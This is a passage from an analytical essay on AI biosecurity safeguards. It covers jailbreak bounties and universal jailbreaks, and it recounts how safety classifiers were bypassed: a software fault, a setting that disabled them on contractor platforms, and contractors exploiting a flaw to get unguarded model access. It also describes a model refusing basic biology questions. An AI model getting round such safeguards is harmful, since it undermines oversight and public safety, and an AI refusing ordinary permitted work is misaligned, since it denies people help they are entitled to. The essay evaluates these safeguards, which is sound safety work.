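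Systems with a zero in the last column may still have universal jailbreaks. Finding none in 1,736 hours is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one per 580 hours, or about fifteen working weeks for one person. Anthropic says in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty had found none in 569,000 attempts on that system, and the final system's zero comes from about a third as many attempts.

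### Outside experts and the standing bounty

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that American and British government testers found a range of weaknesses in the company's classifiers, including universal jailbreaks, both before and after deployment. The testers had help that an ordinary attacker would lack, including unguarded versions of the models, internal documents and the classifiers' scores. Their success therefore overstates what equally skilled outsiders could do with an ordinary account.

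Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's August 2026 report that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding jailbreaks than the company's other sources. He praised the institute but doubted that it came anywhere near the limit of what attackers could do.

Anthropic has also run a permanent bounty since May 2025. It pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, tested on eight biological questions, and more than 100 people take part each month. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since the programme began, counting as public anything a simple internet search would find. Contractors who search criminal markets had found none either, but the company could not tell whether none were for sale or the contractors had not reached the right places.

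This record is most reassuring about novices, who are most likely to rely on jailbreaks they can look up. It is weaker evidence about groups that can develop an attack and keep it secret. Anthropic argues that private jailbreaks often exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing a known one may also stop others it hasn't seen. In 2025 it predicted that an effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Public jailbreaks were available less often than that, but the company took longer than it had hoped to fix the ones that testers reported privately, and was still working on the latest.

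### Traffic that never reached a classifier

An attacker does not have to fool a classifier if it is switched off or if other software fails to act on its flags. An early example came in the 2024 bounty, when a software fault let text through after a classifier had flagged it. Anthropic concluded that faults in the surrounding software can work as well as a jailbreak, and that developers need to test the whole system from end to end.

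In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a far larger failure on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the blocking classifiers did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed them, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations. They produced around 133 million exchanges.

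The cause was a setting intended for internal use, which turned off the blocking as well as the logging that would have alerted reviewers to the traffic. The transcripts still existed, but someone would have had to go back through them to find the problem. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable of the attackers it worries about. It thinks such a person could probably have got a job testing its models.

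To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Employees read the 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a few conversations whose content had both harmless and harmful applications.

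The review is fairly good evidence that there was no open, sustained misuse. A contractor with no classifier to evade had less reason to disguise a request, and Claude Sonnet 5 did pick out hundreds of red-teaming conversations. But people read fewer than 100 transcripts, so the conclusion depends on how rarely the model overlooks a dangerous one. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, which is reassuring only if an attacker needs long ones.

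The same month it closed the gap, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. The Next Web reports that for about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no classifiers blocking their requests. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

Both episodes weaken the company's earlier assurances. In February 2026, Anthropic had written that it would regard any period without working output classifiers as somewhat worse than a period with a universal jailbreak in circulation, and that it expected such periods to be rare. One had already lasted nine months for 50,000 people. Anthropic was also sending identical test prompts through its own service and those of two cloud providers to check that all three blocked the same content, but the tests missed the gap.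 It has since raised its February assessment of the biological and chemical risk from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that similar undiscovered problems exist. Mowshowitz shares this worry and is struck by how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect. If someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he writes, he would think there was a good chance that the person had bypassed them, so that they never read the traffic. The published rates of weaknesses per thousand attempts don't cover this possibility, because they describe only traffic that a classifier reads.

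### Whether "universal" asks too little

Mowshowitz has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks. He argues that an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few problems. If so, an attack that answers one question completely could be all the attacker needs, but it would not count in Anthropic's headline result. Anthropic's bounty produced many narrow successes, including the 30 or more reports that answered the easiest question.

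Anthropic has argued that novices need continuing help, and also that a model's poor strategic judgement limits what anyone could get from a single session. Mowshowitz answers that the attacker may have a sound strategy and lack only a practical detail or piece of knowledge.

Red-teaming cannot settle the disagreement, because it is about attackers. If Anthropic is right about novices, its standard covers the attacks that matter most. The standard fits trained teams poorly, because they can do most of the work themselves and need the model's help with only a few specific problems.

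In a 2026 post on the safeguards for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic proposes a scale for rating cyberattack jailbreaks. It scores each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on (its universality), how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could discover it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if a single output is severe enough, even when the method is narrow or unreliable, but they may not lower it.

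A similar scale for biology would answer much of Mowshowitz's complaint, since a narrow attack on an important bottleneck could receive a high rating. But it would be harder to apply, because nobody can safely test whether instructions for a pathogen work, as security researchers often can with attack software. Rubrics are a crude substitute for such a test.

### What the testers and test sets leave out

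Critics also object that people working for a bounty are poor stand-ins for a government weapons programme. A state can assign a full-time team to the problem, pay far more than $45,000 and keep whatever it finds. Anthropic acknowledges that its bounty would lose its value if jailbreaks sold for more elsewhere, and it watches criminal markets for signs of that.

The objection matters more for novel weapons than for known ones. For known weapons, the attackers in Anthropic's scenario are individuals and small groups, whom several hundred motivated testers imitate reasonably well. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends a standard under which even well-staffed attackers are unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. The closest published tests of that standard are those by government teams and by the experts with automated tools, and both groups succeeded against some version of the classifiers.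 Meeting the standard has become more pressing since June 2026, when Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 could, without safeguards, significantly help well-resourced groups.

High scores on a fixed set of attacks are weaker evidence than either kind of human testing, because the attacks do not adapt. The February 2025 demonstration is the clearest example. Anthropic warns that relying only on synthetic tests can leave a classifier tuned to a limited set of cases, and recommends regular testing by people.

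A model's refusal rate can also be a misleading guide to what it produces when it does answer. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 32 language models 631 requests to design toxin-like proteins and used prediction software to judge whether the sequences looked plausible and toxic. Across the models, the refusal rate had almost no correlation with the rate of worrying sequences (−0.05). One model that refused 42% of the requests produced worrying sequences about as often as another that refused none, because it was better at biology when it complied.

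Refusal still matters. The five models that refused more than 90% of requests produced worrying sequences at most 1.1% of the time. The software's predictions also don't prove that a protein would work. But the study shows why testers can learn little about a model's danger from a moderate refusal rate unless they also know how capable the model is. Quan and colleagues built their own classifier, which cut the rate of worrying sequences to 0.5% or less for every model. This result also comes from a fixed test, so it provides little evidence of how the classifier would fare against people trying to defeat it.

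The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) finds that the effectiveness of AI safeguards in general is often uncertain and varies over time and between applications.

### Layers, weaker answers and delay

The case for classifiers depends on how well the layers of safeguards work together, so no single layer has to be unbeatable. Anthropic reran a sample of the requests from its 2024 bounty against different combinations of safeguards. With refusal training alone, about 14% succeeded. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. Each classifier stopped most of the attacks that had got past the layers before it.

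These percentages are averages over many attempts, most of them poor. An attacker needs only one method that passes every layer, and can then reuse it until the company notices. Layers make such a method rarer and harder to find, which fits the fall in serious weaknesses between the older and newer systems.

Getting past the safeguards can also make the answer less useful. Even a model with no safety training gave acceptable answers to only about 16% of the sampled bounty requests. Anthropic suspects that testers, trying to avoid the classifiers, had changed their questions so much that the answers no longer addressed the original ones.

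Anthropic later measured how much performance a model loses under attack, using two attacks of a kind that could evade its older classifiers. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

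Novices may be worse off than these figures suggest, since those in the 2025 laboratory trial failed to recognise bad advice even from models that were meant to help. Trained biologists would lose much less. The loss of ability also differed between the two attacks, and Anthropic expects that attackers could develop methods that preserve more of it. A more capable model could also lose more ability before its answers became useless.

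Slowing attackers down does little good unless Anthropic uses the time to notice their attempts. One tester needed 30 hours to find a serious weakness in the final system, which is a short time for someone planning a project of many months. Bounty participants could trigger the classifiers thousands of times without consequence, but an ordinary user who did so would risk an investigation and a ban, and could lose a working jailbreak once the company fixed the weakness.

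The evidence that detection works is mixed. Anthropic (2026) states that it disrupted every operation described in its September threat report, including the biological ones, but a company can only report the operations it finds. One of the banned operators returned within days. In February, Anthropic also disclosed that it had given offline monitoring less priority because the results had not been useful enough to act on. It had once presented this slower checking of past conversations as a way to discover jailbreaks in use. For eleven months, no reviewer saw the contractors' conversations.

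## Blocked science and trusted access

Running a classifier now costs little, so the main drawback of classifier safeguards is the legitimate work they block. The second assumption holds only if the amount blocked is tolerable. That amount is hard to reduce in biology, because curing a disease and spreading one often require the same knowledge.

### Why the same question can help or harm

Vaccines are the clearest example. Anthropic explains that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Drug discovery can look just as alarming. To develop captopril, which treats high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist and a poisoner might use the same words to ask how to purify such a toxin.

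Knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses is called dual-use. A classifier has access only to the text of an exchange and not to the purpose behind it, so a skilled attacker can present a dangerous task as ordinary research. Anthropic takes this possibility seriously partly because the US Intelligence Community judged in its 2026 threat assessment that several states probably run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

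With better training, a classifier can learn to tell a school question about cells from a request for help with a toxin, but it cannot separate identical questions from two people with different aims. The developer then has to block both people, help both, or find out who is asking.

### What moving the threshold does

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. As the threshold falls, the classifier blocks more harmless requests for each additional dangerous one it catches, because the remaining dangerous requests look more and more like ordinary science. The table uses invented numbers for a batch of 100 dangerous requests and 100,000 harmless biology questions.

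| Illustrative threshold | Dangerous requests caught | Harmless questions blocked | Extra harmless blocks per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 50 | – |
| 0.5 | 95 | 2,000 | 78 |
| 0.2 | 99 | 20,000 | 4,500 |

Moving the threshold only selects a row of this table. To get a better row, the developer has to improve the classifier.

Anthropic's published figures mostly reflect improvements of that second kind. Its 2024 prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic reported that its improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The system it described in January 2026 flagged 0.05% of traffic.

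The three figures are not strictly comparable. The improved version covered only chemical weapons, while the 2026 system also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 0.05% comes from the shadow deployment in December 2025, which blocked nothing. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the false positive rate could be slightly lower.

### Why averages hide the burden on scientists

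A flag rate of 0.05% is negligible for most customers, but the flags fall mainly on a small group, because people who use Claude to write software or letters almost never trigger a biology classifier. If biologists and chemists accounted for 1% of all exchanges and received all the flags, the classifier would flag 5% of their exchanges. A researcher who sent 40 messages a day would then have at least one blocked on about 87% of days, if each message carried the same independent risk.

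Anthropic's test data have the same limitation. For several of the systems it compared, Anthropic set thresholds so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between ordinary users and a chatbot. A classifier can meet that target and still often block virologists' legitimate work. A fairer measure would be the share of working biologists' exchanges that are blocked, broken down by field.

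### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate classifier will raise mostly false flags if dangerous requests are very rare. Suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of 100 million exchanges, or 50,000. If only 100 of the 100 million are truly dangerous and the classifier catches 95 of them, the other 49,905 flags are false positives, and only about one flag in 500 is right.

Half the flags would be right only if the classifier wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless exchange in a million. At its existing error rate, about one flag in 5,000 would be right if ten exchanges were dangerous instead of 100. Nobody knows how many requests are dangerous, so nobody can calculate the real share of flags that are right.

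Blocking can be reasonable even when only a small share of flags are correct. If each false positive wastes ten minutes, the 49,905 in the example waste about 8,300 hours, or about 88 hours for each dangerous request caught. The blocking is worth that time if the caught requests would have given real help to someone planning an epidemic, but otherwise the time is simply lost. The calculation therefore depends on the first assumption, about whether AI gives attackers meaningful help.

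What a company does with a flag also matters. Sending a question to another model is a small penalty to impose on 500 people to stop one, but banning them all or reporting them to the police would be indefensible. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) separates real-time blocks from action against users, whom the company may warn, restrict or suspend if it suspects violations.

### Claude Fable 5

The most public test of these trade-offs began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) describes it as the public version of Mythos, the company's most powerful class of model. Anthropic had concluded that the model could significantly help malicious users in biology, so it blocked almost all biology questions at launch.

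When the classifier blocks a request, the user still gets a reply from a weaker model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The fallback was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, according to HLTH (2026), and Claude Opus 5 by August.

Journalists at The Verge tried Claude Fable 5 and found that it would not explain cell membranes, mitochondria or how mRNA vaccines work. IT之家's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026) also reports refusals on hay fever, asthma drugs and antibiotic resistance. The model sometimes answered questions such as "what is DNA". It was less strict about chemistry, and described the explosive TNT but declined to explain how to make it.

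Opus 4.8 answered nearly all the blocked questions in full. A student asking about mitochondria therefore lost very little, but blocking the question did not improve safety, because Anthropic supplied the answer a moment later. The block was useful only where it covered advanced research, and Anthropic did not yet have a classifier precise enough to block only that.

Anthropic defends the decision by arguing that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. It expected the blocks to frustrate legitimate biology users and judged that a catastrophe would be worse. The argument about delay is fair for programmers and lawyers, who got a better model sooner. Biologists also lost little, since they could not have used Fable 5 during a delay either. They have a stronger complaint that competitors in other fields had the new model while they did not.

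Anthropic revised the safeguards on 7 August, about two months after the launch. It rewrote the classifier constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It then asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users should see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology, and doctors should get more help with clinical work.

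An 85% cut leaves 15 fallbacks for every 100 at launch, and the launch figure was very high. The percentage also doesn't measure how often the classifier misses dangerous requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" flags harmful and dual-use research, a weaker assurance than a published catch rate.

Anthropic's count of false positives leaves out some harmless requests. Its classifier still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and the company concedes that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research or drug development. Because Anthropic's rules restrict dual-use work, a vaccine researcher's question that triggers the classifier counts as a correct detection, even if it is harmless in the ordinary sense. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* repeated the 85% figure in September, but only for harmless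 questions about elementary biology and medicine. Requests about life sciences research and development still went to Opus models.

How much a scientist loses by using an Opus model depends on the task. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% at designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. On that one measure, a biologist who can use Opus without restrictions loses little. The scores also suggest that withholding the stronger model adds little protection for this kind of work, unless the safeguards on Opus block the dangerous part.

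### Who gets access, and how

Trusted access means looser safeguards for vetted users. Developers use it to distinguish between people who ask identical questions, because vetting provides information about the person that the text does not contain.

Anthropic's trusted access programme for biology is the Life Sciences Verification Program. Members can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards designed for professional research, but Anthropic's other restrictions, such as those on cyberattacks, still apply. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. At that time, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access in the US and abroad. By November, life scientists could apply to use its successor, Mythos 5.2.

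OpenAI has two main routes to trusted access. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its general models. An applicant must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and describe a research purpose consistent with the institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, genomics and supervised teaching. On the form, the organisation also attests that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees access. The organisation must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours.

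The second route leads to GPT-Rosalind, a model OpenAI built for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI introduced it to selected business customers in April and, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), made it available to eligible organisations worldwide only on 11 September. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that OpenAI would reserve it for organisations that do legitimate research, work to improve human health and maintain strong security.

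| Programme | Who can apply | What they get | Notable conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals, through vetted organisations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards | Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a suitable research purpose | General models for approved biology work | Identity checks, staff controls, 24-hour notice of misuse |
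| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations worldwide | A specialised life-sciences model | Legitimate research, strong security and governance |

These checks verify an institution's existence more reliably than its employees' intentions. OpenAI relies on applicants' own statements for several of its requirements, although it can ask for documents before and after approval.

### Complaints and support

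The launch of Fable 5 drew a swift backlash, which pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* attributes to AI researchers. Working biologists' complaints are harder to document, but the companies concede the main one. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, but gives no figure for how many experiments have been delayed.

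Axios reported that an international group of more than 100 scientists had called for stricter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI systems. The group was supporting a different safeguard, which would keep certain abilities out of models and, if it worked, leave developers with less to block afterwards. The call still shows that many researchers accept some restrictions on their own field.

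Gounder (2026), a physician, criticises the present arrangement from the other direction in *Anthropic report*, a response to Anthropic's September report on the scientists it had blocked. Gounder was alarmed that Anthropic had blocked them voluntarily, with no legal guardrails in place.

### Weighing the objections

The most obvious drawback is lost research. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that bind to 12 biological targets, a kind of work that was off limits to Fable 5 users. In laboratory tests by outside organisations, nearly half the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. Many drugs act by binding to a target, so this could speed up an early stage of drug development.

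However, better designs do not lead to new medicines at the same rate. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that many obstacles in drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with scientific ability. Axios pointed out in April that no drug discovered or designed entirely by AI had passed the last phase of clinical trials. A few months without the best model probably delayed few treatments. A permanent restriction would do much more harm, because the gap would affect every later stage of research.

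Small and foreign laboratories have a more lasting complaint. A large drug company has a compliance department that can name an overseer and review who has access. A laboratory with five people may not, and OpenAI's terms require customers to cover certain legal costs if someone misuses their access. For foreign scientists, the AI companies do not fully control the decision about access. Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5 altogether for a time, and restored it to a set of US organisations only after the US government approved.

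The companies have made some financial concessions. OpenAI pays the access costs of selected developers who work on vaccines, diagnostics and early warning systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers discounted plans to academic and nonprofit laboratories and up to $50,000 in credits per project. But lower prices do not solve the eligibility problem, and a discount on a model that reroutes virology questions does not help a virologist. It would be more useful to let universities or national academies vouch for small laboratories that cannot build their own controls.

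Another objection is that private firms are deciding which science may proceed. OpenAI's terms let it suspend a customer at its "sole discretion" and without a refund. By contrast, a US government policy released in July 2026 has researchers assess the risks and benefits of potentially dangerous experiments with a review body at their own institution before the work can go to further review, according to the *Washington Update* from FASEB, which represents biology societies. Scientists who know the field take part, and they judge a whole project instead of a single question.

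That policy governs federally funded research, though, and does not replace the companies' checks. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy mentions the risks of AI but does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biology. Someone has to decide what a model will answer, and for now only the developer can. Scientists could still reasonably ask for published criteria and an independent appeal.

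Anthropic also has a conflict of interest. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported that the company has a biology laboratory and a drug programme. It therefore uses a tool that possible competitors need and also controls their access to it. Nothing suggests that it has refused anyone access for commercial reasons, but outsiders would find its decisions easier to trust if someone else reviewed them.

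Safeguards that scan every exchange also raise privacy concerns, because exchanges can include unpublished results, patient details and trade secrets. Automatic scoring is less intrusive than human review, but the trusted programmes require more than scoring. Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse. Its planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would store the data on the customer's own systems and normally leave any human review to the customer. This would protect a company's secrets well, but it would also make the suspect's employer the first to review a suspicious conversation, which is a weakness if the employer is involved in the misuse.

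The hardest objection to trusted access is that it gives the strongest help to those best able to use it, because the people who pass the checks have the training, equipment and materials that a novice lacks. In Anthropic's scenario for novel weapons, a trained team lacks only one rare specialist, and a model with loosened safeguards might supply that expertise. The scientists in the five September cases were also professionals. Vetting can fail too. Anthropic conceded that many checks on its own contractors could not have stopped even less capable attackers.

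Supporters can reply that skilled people rarely want to cause mass harm, as Amodei argues, and that a known user with a job to lose is easier to deter and investigate than an anonymous one. This argument is persuasive for a small programme. Suppose, for illustration, that one vetted scientist in 100,000 would misuse the access. A programme with 20,000 members would have about an 18% chance of including at least one such person, and one with 200,000 about an 86% chance. Admitting more of the small and foreign laboratories that now lack access would therefore increase the insider risk, unless the companies also limited each scientist to the model capabilities their project requires.

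## How safety levels tie capability to safeguards

The leading developers mostly use safety levels to decide which of their models are dangerous enough to need classifiers and the vetting of biologists. This approach depends on the third assumption, that developers can define dangerous capability and measure it before they release a model.

A safety level combines a capability threshold, a test of whether a model has reached it, and the safeguards required if it has. For example, the threshold might be the ability to give a science graduate significant help with a known biological weapon, the test might be a planning trial, and the safeguards might be classifiers and tighter protection against theft of the model. A developer needs the test to know when to act, and has to work out the safeguards in advance to have them ready to install.

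### The borrowing from laboratory biosafety

Anthropic modelled its levels loosely on biosafety levels, the four grades of containment for laboratories that work with microbes. At the lowest grade, students can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench. At the third, laboratories that study tuberculosis control airflow and restrict entry, because the bacterium spreads through the air and can kill. At the fourth, researchers who work with Ebola wear sealed suits or use sealed cabinets. The precautions increase with the danger, so a laboratory that works only with yeast doesn't have to pay for sealed suits.

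The analogy with biosafety levels is weak on timing. Specialists know how dangerous tuberculosis is from a long record of infections, so a laboratory can build the right facility before the first sample arrives, whereas an AI developer finds out what a model can do after making it. A newly discovered virus is a closer match, since laboratories tend to handle one under strict containment until they know more about it.

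A model's danger can also change after the developer has tested it, because users may find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools, whereas a frozen sample stays much the same. A laboratory tries to let nothing out, but a company that sells access to a model wants its answers to reach millions of people, so it has to filter them. Public health agencies write the biosafety guidance for laboratories, while AI companies write their own thresholds and run most of their own tests.

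### What ASL-2 and ASL-3 required

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force when the company first activated ASL-3. Each ASL had a deployment standard, which covered use of the model, and a security standard, which covered theft of its weights (parameters). Anthropic needed both because a thief with the weights could run the model without any classifier.

| Standard | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |
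|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Usage rules, refusal training, automated detection of misuse, a way to report weaknesses | Safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse |
| Security of weights | Stops most opportunistic attackers | Stops most criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees |

ASL-2 was the baseline for every model. To meet the ASL-3 deployment standard, Anthropic had to map the ways someone could misuse the model and build several layers of defence. Red-teaming had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to do harm. Anthropic also had to monitor the system, fix weaknesses quickly, and set conditions for giving trusted users a less restricted version. It noted that a model with released weights might never pass the red-teaming requirement, since fine-tuning can easily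 remove the safeguards.

Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. Its October 2024 plans included requiring more than one person to approve access to model weights and planting fake weights to expose intruders.

The security standard did not cover state hackers who specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic reasoned that a follow-up test should confirm that the model would add little to what such groups could already do. On 14 May 2025, it also excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the novice scenario requires many people to have unguarded access, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to give them than insider theft. The comparison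 is reasonable, but one insider who posted the weights online could also give many people unguarded access.

In the first version of the policy, "ASL" referred to both models and safeguards, so each model had a level. In October 2024, Anthropic restricted the term to safeguards and introduced separate capability thresholds, which let it match the protection to the danger. For instance, under the 2025 policy, a model that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher required ASL-3 security but not the ASL-3 deployment standard. The change also brought the scheme closer to laboratory practice, where specialists classify microbes into risk groups and laboratories into biosafety levels.

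### How Anthropic decided which level applied

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic ran a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. One trigger was six months of accumulated improvements in prompting, tools and fine-tuning. The other was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. A model with a fourfold increase performs as well as the older model would have if trained with four times the computing power.

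Anthropic estimated that effective compute at the frontier grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, it quadruples in a little under five months (ln 4 ÷ ln 35 ≈ 0.39 years), so the compute trigger would usually have come first.

In the full assessment, Anthropic had to identify the most likely routes to harm and test the model's skills on them. It used versions without safety training, because refusals could hide a model's abilities. Anthropic compared what attackers could achieve using the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year but no specialist training. It also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next assessment. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision.

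Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Suppose significant danger begins at an uplift of 2.8 times, and trial results vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.5, a figure invented for this example. Under an ordinary rule, Anthropic would add safeguards when the measured uplift was above 2.8, but under a precautionary rule it would add them unless the result was below 1.8, two standard deviations under the threshold.

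| True uplift | Chance of safeguards, ordinary rule | Chance of safeguards, precautionary rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (below the line) | 5% | 66% |
| 3.1 (above the line) | 73% | 99.5% |

The ordinary rule would leave more than a quarter of the models at 3.1 without safeguards. The precautionary rule would put safeguards on nearly all of them, but also on most of the models at 2.0, which do not need them. The precautionary rule makes sense if unnecessary safeguards are much less harmful than missing ones.

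When a model required ASL-3 and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures, such as blocking some answers or switching to a less capable model for a given subject. It later handled biology questions to Claude Fable 5 in much the same way. If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic had to withdraw the model until the company could meet the deployment standard, and delete the weights if it could not secure them.

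### Activating ASL-3 without proof

Anthropic applied the precautionary rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after a planning trial proved too imprecise to rule out the danger. It did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) described the possibility of AI helping individuals make such weapons as "uncertain and not yet empirically established".

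Anthropic also interpreted what it meant for safeguards to withstand persistent misuse: it had to identify the most likely ways that AI could help someone make a weapon and put "significant obstacles" along those routes. It rejected stricter readings that would have required it to block even unlikely routes or stop every attempt. It set no numerical target because it had no solid statistics to base one on.

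No safeguard is perfect, so Anthropic had to interpret the standard somehow. But it explained its interpretation in the same document where it declared the standard met, which left outsiders little basis for disagreeing. Its starting point was also low. By Anthropic's account, almost anyone could use a universal jailbreak when it made the commitment, and it aimed to change that.

Besides the classifiers, the safeguards included slower checks of past conversations, vetting of exempted users, a bounty for jailbreaks and a plan for responding to new ones. Anthropic expected to fix many weaknesses within one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers, but allowed weeks or months for attacks that required a new kind of defence.

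### The thresholds now in force

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. The July version, 3.4, was still current on 2 December. In it, Anthropic defines the threshold for non-novel weapons as "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model crosses the threshold for novel weapons if it can replace "the scarce human expertise" that now limits their development.

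The non-novel threshold is close to its 2025 predecessor, except that it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and specifies catastrophic damage. The other threshold has changed more. In 2025, it covered the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and one of Anthropic's examples was "substantially accelerating existing processes". Under the current wording, such acceleration alone no longer meets the threshold.

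Anthropic has also stopped defining future safety levels by lists of controls, which it found "overly rigid", though it still uses "ASL-3" for the protections it has in place. It now recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its safeguards are sufficient once a model crosses a threshold. For non-novel weapons, the argument should show that neither using the model nor stealing its weights would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For novel weapons, it should also cover well-funded and well-staffed attackers. Anthropic thinks meeting the standard for novel weapons would probably require roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to resist most operations by leading state hackers.

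For novel weapons, Anthropic's own plan is less demanding than its recommendation. The company promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider range of uses, and advice to governments on detecting the most worrying threats. It treats the higher standard as an industry-wide goal that it cannot promise to meet alone. Critics see this change as a retreat from its earlier commitments.

In an argument, a developer can account for how the parts of a defence work together, which is hard to do with a list of controls. For instance, a developer with excellent monitoring might justifiably use a more lenient classifier. However, arguments are harder to audit, because judging one takes expertise and access to the evidence, not just a check that each listed control exists. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and says the best solution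 would be for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company's published risk reports "still largely rely on self-reporting".

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, similarly calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that developers may struggle to be as rigorous as those industries because new abilities keep emerging.

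### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open new ones. For biology, OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic has used a 2023 baseline.

Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels, which it defines separately for each kind of risk. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework has a single level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds on its tests, so that a model should trigger an alert before it reaches the critical level.

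| Scheme and level | What the model can do | What becomes due |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training | ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace a rare specialist on a well-funded team | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for more uses |
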